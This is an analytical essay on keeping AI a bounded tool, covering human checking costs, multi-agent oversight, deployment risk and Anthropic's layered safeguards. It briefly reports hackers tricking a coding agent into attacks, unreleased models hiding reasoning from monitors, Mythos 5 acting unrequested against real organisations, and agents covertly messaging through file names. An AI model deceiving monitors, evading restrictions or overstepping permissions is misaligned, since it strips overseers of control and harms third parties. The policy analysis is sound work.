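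Events have mostly supported Gwern's view. Early language models did little except continue text, which is close to what Karnofsky had in mind. Developers then gave them web search and the ability to run programs, and used reinforcement learning to train them to reason at length. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, noted that autonomy still lagged behind the models' other abilities and that major companies were spending heavily to improve it.

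But Gwern's arguments show only that systems which act will beat systems which advise, not that the winners must be free of limits. An agent could run thousands of experiments on a sealed computer with a fixed budget and keep most of the benefit of learning by doing, while still being a bounded tool in the sense used here. So the premise also requires that competition gradually removes the limits, which is more plausible for some limits than for others. A spending cap takes almost no effort to maintain until a task needs more money, whereas a human check takes up someone's time on every task.

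The engineer Eric Drexler thought that AI could become very powerful without any general-purpose agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he expected advanced AI to arrive as a collection of services, in which one program translates, another designs circuits and another tests software. Each would do a bounded job with bounded resources. The collection would become general because some services would develop new ones on demand. Drexler argued that even AI research could be automated as many separate tasks, without any one system having long-term goals.

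The systems the industry has built since then resemble this only from the outside. Usually one general model does the translating, the circuit design and the testing, and a developer makes it narrow by giving it a narrow job. That is a much weaker limit than having only ever learned to translate, which would leave a program unable to break into a server whatever went wrong. A general model told to translate may well be able to break in, so whether it does depends on its training and its permissions.

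### Leaving autonomy out

More recent proposals take general models as given and aim to keep them from becoming autonomous. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, describes artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He thinks systems that combine all three are the most dangerous, and that people could get most of the benefits from systems that lack at least one. For example, the protein-folding program AlphaFold is very competent but narrow, and an ordinary chatbot is general but acts only when prompted.

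Once a capable general model exists, autonomy is easier to add back than generality or intelligence. Those two come mostly from expensive training, while autonomy can also come from what people build around a model, which Aguirre calls scaffolding. A programmer can write a short script that prompts a question-answering model for the next action, carries it out, reports the result to the model and repeats. This restores the step that Karnofsky wanted to leave out.

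Aguirre proposes caps on computing power and strict liability for systems that are high in all three properties, rather than relying on developers to restrain themselves. Under strict liability, developers would pay for harm even if they had taken care. More limited systems would get safe harbours from that liability. This might offset the commercial pressure that Gwern describes, if courts could tell the two kinds of system apart. That could be difficult when the difference is a short script written by a customer.

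Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, would rather leave autonomy out of the model. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his co-authors propose a "Scientist AI", which in Bostrom's terms would be an oracle. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and the other answers questions by weighing those theories. Its answers would be probabilities, and its developers would not train it to imitate or please people, which the paper regards as ways for a model to acquire its own goals.

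Bengio's group suggests using such a system to guard ordinary agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and the software would block the action if the estimate was too high. If the estimates were good, this would take much less effort than asking a person each time. But someone could also use a good enough oracle to find the action that would best achieve a goal, so the programmer's script would work here too. The design protects against a model with bad goals of its own but does little to stop a user from supplying them.

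Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang work at the level of the product. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), they argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, and they define five levels by the role left to the user:

1. Operator: the user directs the work, and the agent helps when asked.
2. Collaborator: the user and the agent plan and work together.
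3. Consultant: the agent leads, but asks for the user's knowledge and preferences.
4. Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs consent for something important.
5. Observer: the user can watch the agent and stop it.

A developer could sell the same model at all five levels, so autonomy is a separate choice in the sense that matters for this premise. Feng and his co-authors also suggest that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. But developers who can choose a low level won't necessarily do so, and Gwern's point was about what happens to developers who choose one.

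In 2025 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies emerging technology, published AI Pathways, two scenarios by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers that run to 2035. In the Tool AI scenario, developers hold back, and society gets many of the benefits people expect from general AI by scaling up controllable systems with limited agency. Nearly all the experts interviewed for the scenarios preferred this future, at least for the near term.

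Much of the support for keeping AI a tool is support for delaying more autonomous systems. When the project was discussed on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter pointed out that only one of the 39 people in his own survey on the forum had voted to ban AI agents. One of the project's organisers replied that people saw Tool AI as a great solution but mostly an interim one, which would leave society better prepared for more autonomous systems later.

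These proposals mainly address loss of control. A system that does exactly what it is told is still useful to criminals, who may also lie to it about the task. The news site Mediasat reports that in August 2026 hackers persuaded the coding agent Cursor that a break-in was only a simulation, and used it to attack seven companies.

### What an hour of checking costs

An invented example shows how strong the pressure against supervision might be. Suppose a task takes a skilled person 10 hours. An AI does it in half an hour, and a person needs an hour to check the result. The job is then about 6.7 times as fast as before with the check, and 20 times as fast without it. A firm that drops the check gets its results three times as quickly as a rival that keeps it.

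The gap grows as the AI gets faster. If a human takes time *h* to do the task, the AI takes *a* and checking takes *c*, the gain is *h* / (*a* + *c*) with checking and *h* / *a* without. In this example, the gain with an hour of checking cannot exceed 10 however fast the AI becomes, while the gain without checking has no such limit.

| What the person checks | Gain if the AI takes 30 minutes | Gain if the AI takes 6 minutes |
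|---|---|---|
| Every result, for an hour | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| Every result, for 15 minutes | 13.3 | 28.6 |
| One result in five, for an hour (average) | 14.3 | 33.3 |
| Nothing | 20 | 100 |

These figures measure waiting time, which often matters less than they suggest. A client who used to wait a week for a report will hardly notice an extra hour. That client saves mostly on wages, and paying for one hour of skilled work instead of ten already captures 90% of the possible saving. The pressure to drop the check is strongest where someone gains by being first, as in trading or defending a network under attack, and where there is too much work for the available people to check.

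Checking also catches faults, a benefit that the speeds don't include. Suppose that 5% of the AI's results contain a serious fault and that an hour spent checking each result catches 80% of those faults. Checking then prevents a fault in 4% of tasks, so it is worth the hour if the average fault would lose the firm more than 25 hours of work. A firm that designs bridges would keep checking, while one that writes product descriptions would not. Neither decision needs a regulator, because each firm bears the losses from its own mistakes.

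The calculation goes wrong when a fault mostly harms people outside the firm. If a fault would make the firm lose 10 hours and strangers lose 1,000, a firm that counts only its own losses will drop a check that saves far more time than it takes. The calculation also goes wrong for rare disasters, because a firm may go years without seeing one and conclude that checking is a waste. Loss of control has both features. So competition will probably remove supervision from some of the work where supervision matters most to everyone else, but it needn't remove it from all work, as the premise seems to imply it must.

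### When checking can be cheaper

Checking an answer takes little effort when a correct one is much easier to recognise than to produce. Mathematics is the best example. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it so that a computer can verify every step. According to Mediasat, about 1,000 agents did the work in the proof language Lean. Punto Informatico's *Claude Fable 5.2 progetta un sistema operativo completo* adds that they needed minimal human intervention.

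Nobody has to watch these agents or trust them, because the verifying program will reject a false step no matter who wrote it or why. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem they care about, but Fermat's theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. The proof is enormous, but only that short statement needs human judgement, so *c* in the example is close to zero.

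Few jobs come with such a statement. Software tests can quickly show that a program does what a buyer wants, but they are poor at showing that it does nothing else. No test can show whether a legal strategy is wise or an interview was fair. To check such work, a person has to understand much of what the AI did, which takes longer for larger tasks.

An operator can also save time by checking only some actions. An agent might draft, search and calculate freely but need consent before it spends money, deletes a file or sends something outside the company. This is roughly the approver's role in the scale by Feng and his co-authors. It works as long as the operator can list the dangerous actions in advance and requests for consent are rare enough for people to read them carefully. Random checks, as in the third row of the table, suit common faults, since a firm that examines a fifth of the results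 will soon learn the agent's error rate. They are nearly useless against a single disastrous action, because checking a fifth of the results would miss it four times in five.

A third way is to read the model's reasoning instead of redoing its work. Developers have relied heavily on the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. But Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports a warning from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that such monitoring may become less effective as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it out. Business Standard, citing anonymous sources in an Axios report, writes that some unreleased models have shown signs of hiding their reasoning or giving misleading explanations that satisfy human monitors. If so, a check that takes 15 minutes today could take an hour again with a more capable model, and because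 that model works faster, an hour's delay would hold up more work.

The remaining option is to have one AI check another, as Bengio's guardrail would. That could remove the human bottleneck, but a checker built from the same model as the AI it checks may miss the same faults. A person then has to check the checker instead of the work, a task that comes up less often but is harder.

### Many bounded tools joined together

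Aguirre thinks people could combine tools into sophisticated systems and still oversee them. A project from November 2026 suggests how hard that oversight may be. According to Mediasat, an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. The model directed more than 1,000 subagents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days without a break. The prototype starts up on a laptop and has an installer, a windowed interface, file storage, and drivers for the network, keyboard and disk.

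Each subagent may well have been a bounded tool, with one piece of code to write or test and no reason to do anything else. The whole system is harder to classify because the engineer set a single goal, and the model divided it into parts, assigned them and combined the results. This makes the system an agent, even if no part of it had a goal that took longer than an afternoon. It could still be a bounded tool if its permissions were fixed and people could check and stop it. Mediasat doesn't report what the permissions were or how closely the engineer watched.

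People could not have checked every part, though. If 1,000 agents had worked nonstop for the eight days, they would have done 192,000 hours of work. Split into half-hour tasks that each take an hour to check, as in the example, that work would need 384,000 hours of human checking, or about 190 people working for a year. Even if only a tenth of the agents were active at any moment, the checking would take 19 people a year. In practice, other agents reviewed the code, and a person could try out the finished system.

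Running the system answers some questions quickly, such as whether it boots. Finding out whether its network driver has a flaw that lets in an attacker takes much longer, and small chances of a fault add up across a large project. If each of 1,000 parts has a 99.9% chance of being sound, and the faults are independent, the chance that every part is sound is about 37%.

Permissions also combine across agents. Suppose one agent may read a firm's confidential files but can't send anything out, and another may send email but can't read the files. Neither can leak the files alone, but together they can if the first is able to leave a note where the second will find it. An operator who sets permissions agent by agent could miss this. To prevent it, someone has to set limits for the whole system, including which agents may communicate.

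Agents may also find ways to communicate that nobody planned. Suppose an operator gives 1,000 agents no way to message one another but lets them all save results to the same disk. They could leave messages in file names, and an agent that found a way around its restrictions could tell the rest. Restricting each agent separately would then not be enough to restrict the group.

It may still be possible to bound a large system. A team of 1,000 agents on a sealed computer, with no network and a fixed end date, is arguably easier to contain than one agent with an email account. The Fermat project shows that people can sometimes check such a team's output with almost no effort. But the boundary has to surround the whole system, and a buyer who wants the team to run a business will want it to have some access to the outside.

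### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about how much to hand over to AI. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture, gave one side a name for the view it opposed, that people will end up handing control to AI. Dean Ball, who is OpenAI's head of strategic futures but was writing for himself, told Axios that this belief was extraordinarily common in AI safety circles. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea" at the *New York Times* DealBook Summit (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, argued on X that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI (TheWrap, *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*).

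Three days later Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, identified Anthropic as the target. Citing unnamed sources, Mills wrote that some employees there had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had told the *New York Times* in February that he favoured turning decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

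Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He opposes letting AI govern, but he distinguished this from giving it more autonomy in particular tasks. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes his examples: "AI driving a car, designing a cancer drug, or writing software end-to-end". He thought more autonomy was clearly desirable in many such cases and would save lives. He would restrict it where AI builds its own successors or where automation destroys jobs too quickly. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that he also warned against relying too heavily on AI-generated safety research, because the systems that produce it may not be trustworthy. He also thought no single party should decide how much autonomy AI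 gets.

The distinction is useful because "handover" can mean both working with little supervision and gaining authority. A system that designs a drug from start to finish may need little supervision and still have no say over anything else. But the line is less clear than Amodei suggests. A hospital system that decides which patient gets the next free bed is doing a set task and also exercising authority over patients. Many such tasks together could shift a lot of power to AI without anyone deciding that AI should govern. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that people will stop understanding finance, politics and science.

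Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without doing anything different in their products. He has a point, since OpenAI and Meta also sell systems that do more and more work with less and less help, and no leading company has offered to stop. According to CIOL, he said Anthropic's approach to automating tasks was not fundamentally different from theirs. This similarity is good evidence for the premise's claim about value, because companies that disagree about the future of humanity all expect customers to pay for autonomy.

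His rivals go beyond the slogan, but they don't propose a way to keep a very capable system a tool. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman, Brockman and the company call for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Wang wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people in every field. Both positions concede a good deal to the critics of separation, because nobody would need to limit a system's capability if permissions and supervision could keep any system a tool.

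In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further, arguing that the companies know a handover is unwanted but have no better plan. The only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not building superintelligent AI. This may be too pessimistic about less capable systems, for which fixed permissions and selective checks still seem workable. His argument is harder to dismiss when AI helps build more capable AI, a case that worries both Altman and Amodei. According to Business Today, Altman thinks preventing a handover means dealing with competitive pressure and unintended transfers of control.

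Amodei has said that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* points out that he did not say where the line should be. According to Anthropic's stock market filing, cited in the same article, Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September. The engineers who review that code are in the position of the checker in the example, and with each faster model, more work is held up while they review.

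## What changes when everyone can use it

Anthropic decides how carefully its own engineers review what Claude writes. Once the company sells the model, each customer makes that decision for itself. The third premise of the case against separation is that nobody can hold every user to the bounded form. A few users who remove the limits may be enough to cause a disaster.

### Small risks and many deployers

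The number of users matters even if each of them is careful. Suppose, purely for illustration, that anyone who deploys a certain agent has a 0.01% chance per year of causing a serious loss of control. A single firm could expect to go 10,000 years between accidents. If *p* is each deployer's chance, *N* is the number of deployers, and accidents are independent of one another, the chance of at least one accident in a year is

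1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

| Deployers | At least one accident in a year | At least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

For 10,000 deployers to be as safe together as 50, each would have to be 200 times safer than before.

Real deployers also differ in how careful they are. If 100 of the 10,000 remove the spending caps and approval steps, and this raises their risk to 1% a year, the chance of at least one accident rises from 63% to 86%. Even if the developer then made the other 9,900 perfectly safe, the chance would still be 63%.

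The arithmetic supports the premise, but the 0.01% is invented, and nobody has a reliable figure for a real system. The formula also ignores how severe each accident is. The world could probably cope with one accident a year like the one in the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5, in which the model's unrequested actions affected real organisations, but it could not cope with even one that nobody could reverse.

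### Copies that fail together

The formula assumes that deployers' accidents are independent, which is doubtful when they all run the same model, since every copy has the same flaws. Suppose instead that the model has a 1% chance of having a hidden flaw. If it does, each deployer has a 1% chance of an accident that year, and if it doesn't, nobody has one. Each deployer's overall risk is still 0.01%, but the chance that at least one of them has an accident is very different.

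| | Independent accidents | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any accident, 50 deployers | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Chance of any accident, 10,000 deployers | 63% | 1% |
| Average number of accidents in a year that has any, 10,000 deployers | 1.6 | 100 |

When deployers' systems share a flaw, adding deployers hardly changes how often things go wrong, but it makes a bad year far worse. For 10,000 deployers, the long-run average is one accident a year in both columns. But a hundred escaped systems in one year would probably do more damage than a hundred spread over a century, because the same few experts would have to deal with all of them at once. Copies of one model might also act alike, or even work together, as Karnofsky imagined.

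The form of access greatly affects how many accidents follow the first. A hundred accidents a year is about one every three and a half days. If a developer hosts the model, notices the first accident and shuts the service down a week later, there will be about two more accidents instead of 99. If people have downloaded the weights, the developer can only publish a warning and a corrected version. If half the deployers ignore both, accidents will continue at 50 a year.

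Hosts can cut off every user at once, as Anthropic did when it took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026. But a host can only shut down what runs on its own servers, so it can't stop a system that has already copied itself elsewhere. Someone also has to notice an early accident. With those exceptions, the third premise is much stronger for downloadable models than for hosted ones.

### Bostrom's urn

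Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation here means at least 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

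To illustrate this, Bostrom imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. If only one person in a million wanted to, that would be about 8,000 people today. He distinguishes four ways for a technology to be a black ball. The second column below gives his examples, and the third gives possible AI equivalents, of which only the race to superintelligence is his own suggestion.

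| Type | Example | Possible AI case | Effect of more users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: mass destruction becomes easy | Homemade nuclear bombs | A model that helps almost anyone make a pandemic virus | Large, since more of them will want to |
| 2a: a few powerful actors gain from destructive acts | A nuclear first strike that the other side cannot answer | A race to superintelligence | Small |
| 2b: many actors each gain from slightly harmful acts | Much worse global warming | Firms that each drop human checks to save time | Large, since the harm adds up |
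| 0: a hidden danger that careful people miss | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | A model that escapes after responsible testing | Small, if the first use is enough |

Limits on access therefore address only some of the ways AI might be a black ball. They also have to be severe to do much against deliberate mass destruction. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause such destruction would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether it would take one such person or thousands to cause it with a new weapon. Halving the number of people with access should do about as little. It does more against accidents. In the example with independent accidents, going from 10,000 deployers to 5,000 lowers the yearly chance of an accident from 63% to 39%.

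Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but says it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His argument is a good reason not to assume that wide access to the next technology will be safe because wide access to earlier ones was, though it gives no reason to think that AI is a black ball. AI differs from the homemade bomb in that a developer can offer it as a service and keep the means of making it. Bostrom proposes something similar for biology, where a few closely monitored companies would synthesise DNA for customers so that nobody else needed to own a machine.

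Once everyone has access to something dangerous, Bostrom thinks only extremely effective policing would work, along with strong global governance where states are the problem. He describes everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, which would cost under 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. He acknowledges that such a system could serve a tyrant and that a world government would be a single point of failure, but he doesn't say whether the protection would be worth it.

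### When one optimist is enough

Wide availability can cause harm even if nobody intends any. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want the common good. Any one of them can take an action that affects everybody. Each member estimates the action's value with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. A single member who mistakes a harmful action for a beneficial one is therefore enough to cause the harm.

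The chance of this is again 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is now one member's chance of mistaking the harm for a benefit. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution and the harm equals one standard deviation. Then *p* is about 16%, so a group of four has a 50% chance of doing the harmful thing and a group of ten has an 82% chance. Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859, which many others could have done but hadn't.

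The decision to publish a model's weights is subject to the unilateralist's curse. If ten developers have similar models and nine decide against publishing, the tenth's choice determines whether such a model becomes public. So there will be too many harmful releases even if every developer is honest and thoughtful. The same is true of users who each decide whether to remove a safety limit. But the argument can't show that any particular release is harmful, because it assumes harm from the start. If publishing would do good, the curse is harmless, since someone will probably publish.

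The independence assumption is doubtful here too. AI companies read the same research and hire one another's staff, so they will often make the same mistake, and ten companies may make only two or three independent judgements. On the other hand, the model leaves out self-interest. A company that gains customers or prestige by publishing has reasons to do so apart from the common good.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence, defer to a vote or an existing rule, or require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. Under one set of assumptions, a member of a group of four should act only if that estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. American microbiologists showed similar restraint in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until scientists agreed on guidelines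 at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following February.

Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history may not support their advice, because people who defied their peers have often done much good. The forum post *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession. Bostrom's group replies that successful mavericks may be more memorable than harmful ones. A good average record is also weak evidence about an action whose worst outcome could outweigh all the earlier benefits, and critics fear such an outcome from releasing a very capable model.

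### Finding faults while they are small

Wide use reveals faults that testing misses, which is a reason not to keep AI in few hands, even though the points above seem to favour doing so. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 sessions. A test of 1,800 scenarios, the number in Anthropic's sandbox test of Mythos 5.2, has less than a 2% chance of triggering it. A public service with a million sessions a day will produce about ten cases on its first day. OpenAI has long defended early release partly on these grounds. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Altman argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand the technology and adapt to it.

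Withholding models can also make their eventual release more disruptive. If a company keeps its models to itself for two years and then releases the latest one, the public has to adjust to two years of progress at once. Schools, banks and courts will have had no chance to practise on weaker versions.

This argument applies to loss of control as well as to misuse, because an agent that oversteps its limits in small ways may alert people before a later one oversteps them in large ways. But it works only for faults that people can notice, survive and fix. If a model would behave well until it was powerful enough to escape, weaker versions would show nothing unusual. Each increase in capability also has to be small, and recent ones have not been. Anthropic's public models more than doubled their score on the Remote Labor Index between September and November 2026.

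The argument also assumes that the developer can correct a fault for everyone, which requires a hosted model. It therefore supports early public access but not, by itself, open weights.

### Defenders and their tools

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argues for wider access in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to a proposal that governments license the development of powerful models. He thinks most people would use full access to create and protect, and that society is safest when experts everywhere can study threats with the best tools. His main precedent is open-source software. Most websites run on code that anyone can inspect, and outsiders often find flaws in it.

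He also points out that if AI can find a weak point in a laboratory or a power grid, its defenders can use AI to find it too. He admits that fixing every machine that prints DNA would be a big job, but says it would be a smaller one than policing every computer that could run a model.

Defenders still have to fix a weakness after finding it, however. An attacker needs only one way in and can use it within hours, while a hospital may take months to update old equipment and may have nobody to do it. Developers can give defenders a head start, as Anthropic does through Project Glasswing, but they have to choose which defenders to include. Howard's argument is strongest for the small organisations that are unlikely to be included.

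Howard's case doesn't deal with loss of control. He writes that models "cannot cause harm without being used", so he would regulate risky uses and leave development alone. That works if harm follows from what the user wants. But the AI Security Institute was using Mythos 5 for a legitimate purpose when the model acted against real organisations. Holding testers responsible might make them more careful, but a model can still cause harm when its user means well. Howard also thought there was plenty of time, citing an estimate that transformative AI had less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. That estimate is hard to rely on after the progress of 2026.

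Better defences help against both criminals and runaway agents, because a server that criminals can't break into is also harder for an agent to use. If most machines were secure, and people cleaned up each infected one before the agent could take over another, it would fail to spread. Unlike a virus, a capable agent would look for new methods, so this protection might not last, but it doesn't require anyone to control every user.

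### Defensive acceleration

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turns this idea into a general programme called "decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants people to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, and to choose ones that don't give more power to a central authority.

He illustrates it with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, and people carry devices that detect the virus. Only about 60% of people put on masks when the device beeps and stay at home when they test positive, but that is enough for each infected person to infect fewer than one other on average. The disease dies out even though 40% of people ignore the rules, whereas in Bostrom's bleakest scenarios a single uncooperative person can cause a catastrophe. Whether wide access to AI is tolerable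 depends a lot on whether its risks can also be contained without everyone's cooperation.

Buterin doesn't think spreading AI widely is enough. He writes that decentralisation without defence doesn't adequately address the danger of AIs disempowering humanity as a whole. He therefore favours tools over highly autonomous agents, and wants users to be legally liable for the harm their AI does, which should lead them to buy systems that stay responsive to their wishes. Where users are too poor to pay for a catastrophe, developers and companies that offer AI as a service should share the liability. He also suggests making people liable when an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause catastrophic harm, which would give every owner of a server or laboratory a reason to secure it.

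Buterin takes seriously the objection that AI may advance too fast to leave time for building better defences. If liability proves too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three major international bodies all signed an approval every week. The scheme would not affect home computers, and nobody could approve one data centre without approving them all.

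Any one of the three bodies could halt AI everywhere, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. "The Unilateralist's Curse", by Bostrom and others, covers such cases, in which one member of a group can spoil something useful. If each body had a 1% chance per week of refusing by mistake, there would be a 79% chance of at least one mistaken halt in a year. That risk may be acceptable, since people can reverse a pause and may not be able to reverse an escape. But the arrangement shows that a defender of decentralisation ends up with a central off switch once loss of control becomes a serious concern.

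Some of the programme is already under way. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Buterin about it, reports that the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a scheme for companies that build defensive technology. The Foresight Institute's second AI Pathways scenario, to which Buterin contributed, is about defensive acceleration. Much of the detail readers discussed concerns general resilience, such as local power networks that can disconnect from the national grid in an emergency.

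Measures like these would help a town survive a cyberattack, whoever or whatever was behind it, but they wouldn't prevent one. They are also expensive. One reader objected that batteries still cost far too much to store several days of power, and the scenario includes a warning that richer places could afford robust backups while poorer ones stayed vulnerable.

### The power of those who hold the switch

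Howard's deepest objection to withholding AI is that it would concentrate political power. Someone with the complete model can retrain it, study it and use it without restriction, while everyone else gets a narrow service that the owner controls. He expects ambitious people to buy, steal or infiltrate their way to full access, until the richest or least scrupulous people control the most powerful technology. He thinks licensing would make this worse, because whoever ran the licensing board would be extraordinarily powerful.

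Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made this worry more specific in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes a country today needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. A leader who replaced them with loyal AI systems would no longer need their consent. The head of an AI project might also build systems that are secretly loyal to him. Or a few insiders might have exclusive use of superhuman abilities in hacking, persuasion and strategy, a danger that strict limits on access would make worse.

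In these cases, the AI does exactly what its controllers want, so this is misuse by insiders. Perfectly solving loss of control would not prevent it and might even make it easier, since a reliable army is more useful to a usurper than an unreliable one. Likewise, breaking up a monopoly on AI doesn't make any of the systems safer to run.

Checking power may not require giving everyone the strongest model, though. Davidson and his co-authors recommend sharing advanced systems with several independent parties and buying AI for critical public services from more than one supplier. In the invented example, going from one deployer to 50 raises the yearly chance of an accident from 0.01% to 0.5% and might be enough to end a monopoly. A further increase to 10,000 deployers raises that chance to 63% and probably adds much less protection against a coup than the first increase did. A society that feared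 both accidents and coups might aim for dozens of independent holders.

If only selected institutions get access to a model, somebody has to choose them, and they need to stay independent. A legislature, court or university that uses a model on one company's servers can lose access whenever the company or its government decides. The ability to shut off the model limits the damage from an accident, but it also gives whoever holds it power over everyone who relies on the model. Fifty such institutions would therefore be a weak check on the company. Giving them the weights would make them a stronger check, but then nobody could stop all the copies at once.

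Governments are unlikely to limit their own armed forces in the same way. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI, and he expects safety rules to exempt both militaries and the companies that work closely with them.

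## Limiting what the public version can do

A developer can offer partial access to its strongest model by running it on its own servers and selling a service that does most of what the model can do. Toby Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, worked out the theory of such services when the leading example was GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI let approved customers use over the internet. The approach, which he called structured access, aims to let people use a model's safe abilities without making the dangerous ones widely available.

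### Shevlane's two requirements

The developer first has to restrict how people use the system. It can do this in the software, for example by filtering answers, or through its dealings with customers. A developer that doesn't want its model diagnosing patients could remove medical material from the training data. Shevlane points out that it could also just turn away anyone who wants a diagnostic tool.

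The developer also has to stop users from undoing the restriction. Someone with a copy of a model can retrain it to do what its makers left out, and someone with the code and data can train a new one. Even careful restrictions therefore give little protection once people can download the model.

Hosting makes it possible to meet both requirements, because a host can let people use a model without giving them the file. Shevlane illustrates the alternative, releasing the file, with DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried about its offensive replies. They published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could get no text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them everything the model could produce, including the offensive replies. He concludes that a developer can't release just enough information about a model to allow only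 its good uses.

Developers can try to lock a model that runs on other people's machines. Researchers have encrypted a model's weights so that it works only with a secret key, and have built networks so sensitive that further training ruins them. Shevlane considers this approach difficult because it is harder to control what people do with software on their own computers. He notes in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* that the effects of a technology often become clear only when it is too late to reverse them, whereas a developer that hosts its model can limit what it does for everyone after discovering a harmful use.

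### How Fable passes a request to an older model

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the fullest current test of the idea. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the first model of this class, Mythos Preview, only to selected defenders, and said it hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough. In June it decided the safeguards were sufficient. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, so the public and restricted products differ only in the systems around the model.

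Fable's filters cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation, and work on building frontier AI models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a request for help with hacking goes through these steps:

1. As Fable processes the text, a small detector called a probe reads the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally. The probe screens all traffic.
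2. If the probe finds something suspicious, it passes the exchange to a separate language model that Anthropic has trained as a classifier.
3. The classifier weighs the exchange together with the probe's verdict and decides whether to block it.
4. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model then answers in Fable's place, and the user sees a notice naming it. Programmers who call Fable from their own software get a refusal with a reason, unless they have chosen to let the older model answer.

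Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of forbidden exchanges and on attacks that its automated testers generated. The company gave extra weight to long tasks in which an agent takes many actions, because those make large-scale abuse possible.

The older model was Claude Opus 4.8 in June. How much protection the switch gives depends on how far Opus 4.8 lags behind, and that varies a lot between tasks. These are Anthropic's own results:

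| Task | Mythos 5, no safeguards | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Turning known Firefox crashes into a working attack | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| Progress towards exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% |
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

When Opus 4.8 takes over, a user loses nearly all help with attacking Firefox but very little help with reproducing known flaws.

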